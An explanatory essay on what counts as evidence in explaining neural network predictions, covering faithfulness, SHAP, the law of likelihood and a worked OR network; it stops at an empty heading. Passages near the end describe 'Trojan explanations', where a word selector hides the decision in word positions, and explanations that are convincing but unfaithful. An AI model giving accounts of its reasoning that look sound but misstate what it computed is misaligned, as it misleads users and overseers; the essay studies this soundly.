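# What counts as evidence in explaining neural network predictions

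## What can be recorded when a network makes a prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as an image, a patient's record or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a class, a risk or a probable next word. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts its numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Since no engineer writes the rule that connects input to output, a network can be very accurate while its users still don't know why it gave a particular output for a particular input.

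Research into why neural networks make particular predictions goes by several names, chiefly interpretability and explainable AI. Evidence here means information taken from a model and offered in support of a claim about why it made a prediction. Such information is plentiful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that researchers can readily observe and alter the internal states of an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain. How much they can record depends on their access to the model. Someone who can only send queries to a company's model sees little beyond inputs and outputs, while someone who has the network's files can record everything described below.

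### Inside a network

The simplest common design is the feedforward network, described in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The network is a chain of functions, such as f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x))), and each function is a layer. The last is the output layer. The others are called hidden layers because the training data specify what the whole network should output, but not what each of these layers should produce.

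A layer consists of units, each of which multiplies every number it receives by a separate weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, but the activations vary with the input. In a classifier, the output layer usually produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

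Two inputs and two hidden units are enough to show all of this. Take a network with inputs x1 and x2 that computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

All four weights from inputs to hidden units are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, and the output weights are 1 and −1. When each input is either 0 or 1, there are only four cases:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
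| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so on these inputs the network computes the logical function OR. Its hidden layer comes from the textbook chapter, which uses the same two units to compute XOR ("exactly one of the inputs is 1"). Only the output weight of h2 differs, which is −2 in the chapter and −1 here. Changing this weight from −1 to −2 changes the function from OR to XOR but leaves the activations of the hidden units the same in all four cases.

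Real networks are messier than this example. According to the textbook, training would not usually produce whole-number weights even for XOR. Real networks can also be too large to examine in full. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, call it impractical to go through all 175 billion parameters (weights and biases) of the language model GPT-3.

Gradients can also be recorded. A gradient lists, for each number that feeds into a result, the rate at which the result changes when that number alone changes by a tiny amount. As AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe training, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was, and training then shifts each parameter against the gradient of that loss. The gradient can also be calculated for the activations of any layer or for the input itself, where it measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes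 there. To explain a prediction, analysts often use the gradient of an output score rather than of the loss.

In the OR network at input (1,1), a small increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 by the same amount. Since y is their difference, its slope with respect to x1 is 1 − 1 = 0. The same holds for x2, so the gradient of y is zero. In the other three rows of the table, y strictly speaking has no gradient. At (1,0), for example, x1 + x2 − 1 is exactly 0, the point where ReLU bends, so lowering x1 lowers y but raising x1 leaves y unchanged.

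In most language models, attention weights can also be recorded. These models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and they hold a separate vector of activations for each word or word piece in a text. An attention layer updates the vector at one position with a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it can draw on. The attention weights are the weights in that average, so they are never negative and they sum to 1. Despite their name, they are more like activations than learned weights, because the network computes them afresh for every input. Lecture slides from San Diego State University (SDSU) give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". The word "it" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. In a model that processes the whole sentence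 at once, attention allows the vector for "it" to take in the word "tired" or "wide", which shows what "it" refers to. Barez and colleagues recount the dispute over whether a large attention weight, such as one between "it" and "chicken", helps explain a model's output.

### One prediction or the whole model

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, distinguishes between local and global explanations. A *local* explanation concerns a single prediction or a group of nearby ones, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular applicant. A *global* explanation concerns the behaviour of the model as a whole, such as how the bank's model treats applicants in general.

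*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the distinction between local and global explanations mathematically. It treats an explanation as a simple model T that stands in for the network f. A good explanation has low complexity and low error, meaning that its outputs are close to those of f. For a global explanation, one measures the error over the part of the input space where people intend to use the network, and for a local explanation of the prediction at x\*, over all inputs within some distance r of x\*.

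Both definitions are easy to try on the small network. If the region of interest is the four binary inputs, "y is x1 OR x2" has no error and is very simple. It fails once fractions are allowed, because (0.3, 0.3) gives 0.6, which is not a truth value. In a ball around (1, 1) with a radius below about 0.7, x1 + x2 never drops below 1 and the output stays constant, so the model "y = 1, whatever the inputs" is exact. The definition counts this as a perfect local explanation, even though it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know why the output was 1.

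One difficulty is that "why" doesn't specify what the prediction should be contrasted with. AlRegib and Prabhushankar separate "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" and illustrate the difference with a photograph that a network classifies as a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. To answer "why spoonbill?", one can point to the bird's head and body. But a flamingo has much the same shape and colour, so explaining the same prediction to an ornithologist who asks "why not flamingo?" requires pointing to the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S-shape.

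*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language models, says that customers and physicians need local explanations because they deal with particular decisions, while developers who want to improve a component may prefer global ones. The survey counts scores for individual inputs and displays of attention weights as local. It counts probing (training a small model to read a property off the activations) and the study of internal mechanisms as global. The boundary is loose, since many local results can add up to a global picture. A global explanation doesn't automatically give a local one, though. Someone who knows that the small network computes OR can predict that (1,1) gives 1, but still has to decide whether to credit x1, x2 or both.

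European law now gives people a right to local explanations. In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that a person in this position has a right to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision in their own case. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* cites paragraph 59, where the court rules out both a complex mathematical formula and a detailed step-by-step description because neither is concise and intelligible enough. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that it might be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would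 have changed if their personal data had been different. The court was setting a standard of intelligibility, so its ruling leaves open how to check whether an intelligible explanation is correct.

### The model or the world

A model can depend heavily on an input that is unrelated to what it predicts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very simple example. The goal is to recover a signal s from two measurements. The first, x1 = s + d, mixes the signal with a disturbance d, and the second, x2 = d, contains only the disturbance. The model x1 − x2 recovers s perfectly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, even though x2 by itself carries no information about s.

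Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading, and an analyst will then find that age affects the model's output. This is true of the model, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that age is related to the disease. Avoiding this mistake requires knowing something about the data as well as the weights, because the same weights would have a quite different role if the inputs were independent of each other.

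Both kinds of question are legitimate, and in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between them depends on who is asking. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, while a cancer biologist wants to know about genes rather than one particular model of them. To show that the answers can differ, they trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed importance scores in two ways, both of them correct. One gave body mass index no importance because the model never used it. The other gave it some importance because it takes account of correlations in the data.

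Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two aims model audit and scientific inference, and show why the individual parts of a neural network are of little use for scientific inference. In their example, models predict the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils. A linear model with one input gives 10.46 + 0.77 × (grade in Portuguese, measured from the average), where 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese and 0.77 is the strength of the association. A three-layer network with all the available inputs predicts better, with a mean squared error of 8.9 against 16.0, but no single weight in it corresponds to anything about pupils. A large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues think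 scientists can still learn about the world from such a network, provided they treat it as a whole and start from a question about the world.

Why a network made a prediction is an audit question, about what the network computes. The small network computes OR whether or not OR is the right rule for any task.

### A full record of one prediction

For the input (1,1), anyone with a pencil can fill in the following record.

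| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Weights from inputs to hidden units | all 1 |
| Hidden biases | 0 and −1 |
| Output weights | 1 and −1 |
| Activations (h1, h2) | (2, 1) |
| Output y | 1 |
| Gradient of y for x1 and for x2 | 0 and 0 |
| Output after setting x1 alone to 0 | 1 |
| Output after setting x2 alone to 0 | 1 |

The weights and the input together let us derive the output: 1 + 1 = 2, 2 − 1 = 1, and 2 − 1 = 1 again. For a network this small, the derivation may feel like an explanation, but for a much larger one it is not enough. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that researchers have every weight and operation of an image classifier, and in that sense a complete description, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Methods have improved since, but Barez and colleagues still describe accounts of internal mechanisms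 as often incomplete.

More data of the same kind may not help either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated a chip from early home computers that engineers understand fully, modelling all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three video games. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience and found plenty of structure, but nothing like the account of registers and adders that engineering students learn. Removing transistors one at a time identified some that only one game needed, although these transistors do simple jobs such as addition and none is specialised for a game.

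People want a description shorter than the record. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a trained network should at least have some description more compressed than a list of all its weights and activity values, but concedes that nothing guarantees a satisfying one. The small network has such a description, "OR", but it doesn't appear anywhere in the record.

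No single line explains the output at (1,1) either. The weights and biases are the same at (0,0), where the output is 0. The activations (2, 1) also occur in the textbook's XOR network, where the output is also 0. The output itself is what needs explaining. Setting both inputs to 0 drops the output to 0, but the gradients are 0 and setting only one input to 0 changes nothing, so someone could wrongly conclude from those results that neither input contributed to the output.

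## Evidence, interpretation and explanation

Someone who has the full record of the small network at (1, 1) can still ask why the output is 1. According to Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, this person lacks an interpretation, which is a hypothesis people form about what the evidence from the model means. The article appeared in a medical research journal, but its definitions apply to any model. The group first published the same formulas in a preprint, *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022).

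### Data plus a hypothesis

Let M be the model, x the input and ŷ the prediction. Rizzo and colleagues define evidence, e, as any objective information that stems from the model and can give insight into its inner workings. Their examples include attention weights, parameters and gradients. An evidence extractor, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the computational method that obtains it:

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

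An extractor does not have to use everything in the brackets. Reading the small network's eight weights and biases requires only M, while computing its hidden activations also requires x. The weights are global evidence because they are the same for every input, while the activations (2, 1) are local evidence about the prediction at (1, 1).

An interpretation, g, assigns a meaning to the evidence and so turns it into an explanation, E. For one prediction, E = g(e, x, ŷ, M), and for the whole model, E = g(e, M). In both cases, E has to answer a user's "why" question. Formally, g is a function, but in practice it is usually a sentence, such as "the larger the attention weight, the more that word mattered to the output".

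The same kind of evidence can also support either a local or a global interpretation. With a classifier that separates dogs from cats, an analyst could use one picture's attention weights to say which parts of that picture mattered, or pool the weights from a whole dataset and look for recurring groups of ears or tails.

Rizzo and colleagues treat g as a guess about what some of the model's steps do, because a model can reach the correct output in more than one way. A network could tell zebras from salmon by their stripes and gills or by the savannas and rivers in the background, and its answers on ordinary photographs would be the same. A good guess is testable and makes clear which variable is supposed to depend on which. They also borrow a warning from Tim Miller's survey of explanation in the social sciences that people tend to explain behaviour by attributing beliefs and intentions.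 If people explain a network this way, the explanation may be plausible (convincing) without being faithful (accurate about what the model computes).

The main advantage of the definition is that it separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about how to interpret it. Two analysts can have the same attention weights and still disagree about whether a large weight marks an important word, and rerunning the extractor will not settle the dispute.

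### SHAP and linear regression

SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives each input a score for its effect on a prediction. It would be natural to call these scores the evidence, but Rizzo and colleagues do not. In their analysis the evidence is the set of predictions that the model makes for inputs near x. The interpretation is that the model behaves, in this neighbourhood, like a simple sum:

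h(z′) = β0 + β1z′1 + β2z′2 + …

Here z′1 is 1 if the first input is present and 0 if it is absent, and β1 is that input's score.

The small network is a good place to try this. Let the value 0 stand for an absent input. The evidence about the prediction at (1, 1) is then the four outputs in the earlier table. SHAP scores an input by what it adds to the output, averaged over the orders in which one could add the inputs. Adding x1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its score is 0.5. The same goes for x2, which gives

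h = 0.5z′1 + 0.5z′2

This sum correctly gives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), but it gives 0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the network outputs 1. Another interpretation, that either input would have been enough, fits all four predictions. An analyst who reports only the scores 0.5 and 0.5 has already chosen the sum over this interpretation.

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only method of its type with three desirable properties, but they did not measure its faithfulness directly. Rizzo and colleagues accept this result as "requirements-based" faithfulness. One of the properties, local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the prediction. The scores above also add up, which shows that local accuracy doesn't guarantee that the sum describes how the network behaves when an input is missing.

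For linear regression, f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …, the evidence is the list of coefficients. The interpretation is that, when all inputs are on a common scale, an input with a higher coefficient contributes more to the prediction. Rizzo and colleagues write that there are "no doubts" about its faithfulness.

A linear model's coefficients alone do not seem enough to explain a single prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credit score is 0.8 × income + 0.3 × age, where both inputs are measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant has an average income and is two standard deviations older than average. Income then contributes 0.8 × 0 = 0 to the applicant's score and age contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, although income has the larger coefficient. The coefficients are how much the score changes per unit of each input, but explaining this applicant's score also requires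 multiplying them by the applicant's values.

### Scoring the evidence

Rizzo and colleagues also define a measure of how much of a model a piece of evidence could explain. This explanatory potential, ε(e), is the extent to which the evidence influences the model's chain of computing steps. One can count the steps that the evidence bears on (breadth) or estimate how much of each step it covers (depth). In their examples, the potential of attention weights is the number of parameters in the attention layer divided by the number in the whole model. For SHAP, it is the share of all possible nearby inputs for which the analyst collected predictions. The coefficients of a linear regression have the maximum potential because they describe the model completely.

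A second number, φ, expresses how accurately the interpretation describes a given step. The group suggests combining the two into a score for the faithfulness of the whole explanation:

Φ = Σ εi φi

The sum runs over the steps i that involve the evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose an explanation covers two layers with potentials of 0.5 and 0.2, and describes them with accuracies of 0.4 and 0.9. Then Φ = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38. Rizzo and colleagues offer the formula only as one possible definition of the score.

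If potential (ε) is a share of parameters, the full list of weights always gets the highest value, 1, even when the model is far too large for anyone to read an explanation off the list. The other part of the formula, φ, has no value until someone proposes an interpretation, and even then there is no agreed way to measure it. Rizzo and colleagues note that formal proofs of faithfulness are missing and that researchers rely on a variety of tests. This weakens the defence that ε isn't supposed to measure readability and that a bad interpretation will have a low φ. In practice, ε is the part that people can calculate, and it increases with the number of parameters included, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

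A component's share of the parameters does not measure its importance either. In the small network, the output weight of h2 is one of eight parameters, a share of 0.125, but it alone determines whether the network computes OR or XOR.

The ratio for SHAP fails for a different reason. When inputs can take any value in a range, every neighbourhood contains infinitely many of them, so any finite set of predictions covers a zero share of the neighbourhood. Rizzo and colleagues require ε to be above zero for an explanation to be faithful, so no SHAP explanation of such a model could be faithful to any degree. The general definition also fits gradients poorly, because a gradient that an analyst calculates after the prediction has no influence on the computation, unlike an attention weight, which the network multiplies by.

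### What the definition lets in

Almost anything one can extract from a network qualifies as evidence under this definition. For example, the random weights of an untrained network are objective, come from the model, and, as a complete list, have the maximum explanatory potential. They are the right place to look for why that network gave a particular output. But an analyst searching for a learned rule could collect just as much evidence, with just as high a score, from an untrained network as from a trained one.

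The only requirement is that the information "can reveal insights", and Rizzo and colleagues give no test for whether it does. This matters in practice because apparent insights are easy to produce. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that automatically written descriptions of what parts of a network respond to can score highly even when the structure they describe is random.

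The framework also draws the line between evidence and interpretation inconsistently. Rizzo and colleagues include a decision tree that mimics the original model among their examples of evidence. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as "is income above 30,000?", that ends in a prediction. To build one as a surrogate, an analyst fits a tree to the network's predictions, assuming that a manageable number of questions can capture what the network does. That assumption is a hypothesis about the model. In the SHAP case, the group classed the predictions as evidence and the simple additive model as the interpretation. A surrogate tree plays the same part as the additive model, so it should also count as an interpretation.

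The word "objective" also needs care, because every number in an analysis may be an accurate reading from the network, but which reading reaches the user depends on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines claims about circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that supposedly carry out some behaviour. The claims concerned where the circuit lies and how many parts it involves. Analysts can defend many ways of running such an analysis, and when the study compared pairs of them, the resulting claim differed in 73% of cases. About 48% of the analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Even a claim with only two possible values differed in 39.5% of pairs.

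### Evidence as support

Philosophers of science generally use the word "evidence" differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* describes evidence as what confirms or refutes theories, and it separates what sort of thing evidence is from what makes it evidence for something else. In ordinary speech a bloody knife is evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objects that nobody can explain a knife, calculate its probability or deduce anything from it, though one can do these things with a proposition, such as that the knife is bloody. Similarly, a file of weights supports nothing until someone states a fact about it and a hypothesis that the fact bears on.

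A common way to make "bears on" precise is to compare two hypotheses, H and H′. The data e support H over H′ when

P(e|H) > P(e|H′)

Data e support hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 if P(e|H1) is greater than P(e|H2), where P(e|H) is the probability of obtaining e if H is true. Statisticians call this rule the law of likelihood, and many also use the ratio of the two probabilities to measure how strong the support is.

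Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "wolf", and an analyst produces a heat map, a picture that marks the parts of the photograph with high importance scores. The map highlights the animal's head. Hypothesis H is that the classifier uses the head, and H′ is that it doesn't. If the probability of getting this map is 0.9 (an invented number) under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the map supports neither. This could happen if the method tends to highlight sharp edges, whatever the classifier does with them. The map would still be evidence in the sense of Rizzo and colleagues, and it might look convincing.

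Now suppose the probability under H′ is only 0.3. The ratio is 3, so the map supports H. How confident the analyst should be in H depends on how probable it was beforehand. If H and H′ were equally probable, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability of H rises from 50% to 75%. If H had a probability of only 10%, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and its probability rises to 25%, so H is still more likely false than true.

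In the small network, the comparison needs no invented numbers. Suppose an analyst knows the hidden layer but not whether the network computes OR or XOR. The hidden activations are the same under both hypotheses, as is the output at (1, 0), so neither observation favours one hypothesis over the other. An output weight of −1 for h2 is certain under OR and impossible under XOR, so finding that weight shows that the network computes OR. Joshi and colleagues give a physical parallel with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them, however carefully, will not show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will.

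Some philosophers and statisticians think one should report only the comparison, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls likelihoodism. The view is appealing here because it's hard to say how probable "the classifier uses the head" was before anyone looked. But it only assesses H relative to H′, and both may be false. It can also favour a contrived rival, because someone who has already seen the heat map can always invent a hypothesis that guarantees exactly that map.

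The source of the probabilities is also a problem. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a blog post by a critic, notes that proponents tend to restrict the law to simple statistical hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each possible result. "The classifier uses the head" doesn't do this, because it leaves open how the classifier uses the head and how the heat-map method would respond. The 0.9 or 0.3 is therefore a guess unless it is checked empirically. To estimate P(e|H′), for example, an analyst could run the same method on classifiers known to ignore the head and count how often a similar map appears.

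### Keeping both senses

Treating evidence as data lets people store, share and reproduce it before they agree on what it means. It also helps them locate mistakes, since a bug in the extractor needs a different fix from a false hypothesis. Treating evidence as support forces the analyst to state a claim and a rival, and to ask whether the data would have looked different if the rival were true.

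In *What Counts as Scientific Data*, Leonelli (2015) draws largely on biology to argue that research outputs count as data when researchers, at a particular point in an inquiry, take them to provide evidence for a claim that interests them. These outputs have no truth value by themselves. Applied to networks, this means that a table of activations may be worth keeping for many purposes, but how good it is as evidence depends on the claim it is used to support.

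A result that strongly supports a modest claim can therefore be poor evidence for a more ambitious one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If an analyst can predict refusals from the activations at one layer, this supports the claim that one can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise sorts claims about features, the properties that a network represents, into six levels, each requiring its own evidence.

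Joshi and colleagues measured how often researchers claim more than their methods support by having AI models compare the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified, for instance by stating that a model "encodes" something when the researchers had only shown that they could decode it. The exact figure is uncertain because it falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused, and seven AI models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured language, not whether the findings were correct. Still, about half is a high rate for a field whose readers include people who make decisions about safety.

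One proposed remedy is to grade claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) outlines a scale from A to E and a simple tool in which a language model checks a written explanation for explicit evidence on each of a list of guidelines. The tool could catch a missing test, but it might still accept a heat map that would look the same under either hypothesis.

Evidence about a model's reasons also differs from evidence that its answer is correct. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that describe their internal decision process from systems that output evidence to justify a decision. Its scheme for grading written explanations concerns justification, and it leaves out fidelity as a criterion because fidelity relates to a model's internal workings. A model might pick the right answer in a reading test because it is the longest option,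 then quote a sentence from the passage that supports it. The quotation is excellent evidence that the answer is right but no evidence about why the model chose it. Even Rizzo and colleagues use the word in another sense when they discuss medicine, where "evidence" means the genomic sequences, scans and clinical notes that a model processes, which don't stem from the model.

### Does a false explanation count as one?

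Rizzo and colleagues follow Miller in treating an explanation as an answer to a why-question. By itself, this definition allows misleading answers. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1. "The output at (1, 1) is 1 because both inputs are 1" answers the question, but a listener would naturally conclude that the network needs both inputs to be 1. Definitions of explanation differ on whether such an answer is a bad explanation or not an explanation at all.

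*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a permissive definition of an explanation: "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". Its first principle requires only that a system supply something of this sort. Two other principles require that the intended audience understand the explanation and that it correctly reflect how the system produced the output. On this definition, the raw list of weights could be an explanation, and so could the misleading answer about both inputs. Rizzo and colleagues would reject the weights because they lack an interpretation, but would accept the misleading answer and give it a low score for faithfulness.

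James Woodward's account, which is influential in the philosophy of science, is stricter. It requires an explanation to include a generalisation that is at least approximately true and shows how the outcome would have differed in other circumstances. For the small network, "the output is 1 if at least one input is 1" meets this condition. It correctly gives 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). The rival rule "the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1" is also right at these two points, but wrong at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Checking a rule against only the actual case and one contrasting case can therefore let a false rule pass.

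Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a hypothesis about what some part of a model does, together with evidence that the hypothesis is accurate. On this definition, attention weights and input scores are not explanations by themselves because they don't include a hypothesis, although they may help to support one. In one example, the hypothesis is that part of a model creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is a short calculus proof. If the part computes β1(age − 50)² + β0 with β1 positive, the curve's slope is zero at 50 and the curve bends upwards. A patient can understand the hypothesis without following the proof.

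Merry and colleagues also require an account of how the parts combine, which is easy to give for the small network on binary inputs. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are 1, and h2 is 1 only when both are. Subtracting h2 from h1 removes the extra count when both inputs are 1, so the result is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The table of four cases confirms each of these statements. This account comes much closer to a satisfying answer for the input (1, 1) than any single line of the record did.

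The requirement also leads Merry and colleagues to disagree with Rizzo and colleagues about linear regression. For Rizzo and colleagues, the coefficients have maximum explanatory potential no matter how many there are. Merry and colleagues consider a regression with 10,000 inputs. One can explain each coefficient separately and correctly say that "all 10,000 add up", but for most audiences that doesn't explain the model. An explanation would need meaningful groups of inputs, and there may not be any. By contrast, they fully explain PREDICT, a model of the risk of cardiovascular disease that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. It has 12 predictors, which they arrange into four clinical groups.

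Merry and colleagues are more pessimistic about dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, which have 2^336 possible subsets, or about 1.4 × 10^101. They conclude that finding the meaningful parts is intractable. Nobody could check every subset, but researchers can instead test a hypothesis about a particular unit or layer. The small network is dense too, and explaining it took one hypothesis about each hidden unit and one about how they combine.

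## Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The misleading answer that the small network outputs 1 at (1, 1) "because both inputs are 1" would satisfy many people. It is plausible but not faithful, a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

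Suppose developers train a second model to write reasons for the first model's decisions, using human-written reasons as examples. The text will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes it match what the first model computed.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. To extend their example, suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the model actually relied on the defendant's postcode. The judge might have set aside a prediction based on a postcode, but now has no reason to look further. A false explanation that looked odd would at least have raised suspicion, so a convincing one may be the worst kind.

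### Can people recognise a faithful explanation?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. To tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, a person would already have to understand that reasoning, and then wouldn't need the explanation. Ratings therefore measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with the words or image regions that people have marked as important also measures plausibility, because the marks show how people would solve the task.

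*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, illustrates the problem with heat maps for a photograph of a bird. If a map highlights the background, the model may have relied on the background, or it may have used the bird while the heat-map method failed. A map that highlights the bird is ambiguous too, because a flawed method can highlight the bird even when the model relied on something else.

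People can reject some explanations of a model without understanding the whole model. The mortality model that Chen and colleagues trained did not use body mass index, so anyone who knows its inputs can reject an explanation that mentions it. This limits the argument, but it doesn't justify relying on ratings, because the rejection depends on knowing something about the model rather than on how good the explanation looks.

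People can also test an explanation by using it to predict the model's output instead of rating it. In this test, called forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, participants see the input and the explanation but not the model. Their success rate indicates, imperfectly, how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour, since participants would also score perfectly if the explanation simply gave away the output.

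An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

Researchers still validate their work with ratings. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) supports its faithfulness score partly by having language models rate 100 explanations from 0 to 10, as a stand-in for human assessment. Language models also judge how an explanation looks, so using them in place of people does not answer the objection. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.89 between its explanations and the model's own written reasoning, but this is evidence of faithfulness only to the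 extent that the written reasoning is itself faithful.

### Faithful to a degree

Researchers often show that a method is unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg think such counterexamples are too easy to find, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and so will diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and they want a scale for judging when a method is faithful enough to use. One could measure faithfulness separately for each model and task, or for regions of the input space or even single inputs.

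But an explanation can leave something out without being wrong. "y is x1 OR x2" omits the hidden layer and is still exact for all four binary inputs. Strict faithfulness seems possible for modest claims like this one, and the argument against it applies better to ambitious claims about large networks.

A scale also requires deciding how much is enough, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that few tests come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. An average may not help the judge. If a method explains the prediction correctly for 95 of 100 defendants, the judge may be looking at one of the five wrong explanations. Scores for single inputs would help, but Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact definition of such scores as a challenge to the field.

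The most faithful explanation would be a complete and unreadable description of the network, so it is not always the best one. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, think the right level of detail depends on the use. Someone debugging a model needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust a prediction.

### Accurate but misunderstood

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that faithfulness was not enough. They examined text classifiers in which a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably receives nothing else.

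Training may produce a selector that in effect makes the decision itself. It could select words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one, and the predictor could then use the position and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could happen, they trained another classifier to predict a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. On news articles, where random guessing scores 25%, it scored between 35% and 42% for three kinds of selector. In some other settings it barely beat guessing. The positions therefore sometimes carry information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it.

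In a fictional example, a model's selector passes only the word "disappointed" from a film review to the predictor, which wrongly classifies the review as negative. The selector picked this word only because the review also mentions Iran, which the model associates with negative reviews. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but a reader would wrongly conclude that "disappointed" determined the prediction.

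People tend to attribute intentions to a model, such as "it summarised the review and then judged the summary". Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *aligned* if the model behaves in the way that people infer from it. They propose reversing the order, so that the model first classifies the full text and the selector then has to find words that lead to the same prediction by themselves. The highlighted words then support a decision already made, and nobody should take them for a complete list of causes. On the small network at (1, 1), either x1 or x2 alone would pass this check.

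Alignment depends on the audience, since a highlight that misleads a customer may not mislead a developer. Measuring it requires studying people to learn what they infer from an explanation, then examining the model to check whether that inference is true.

### Kinds of test

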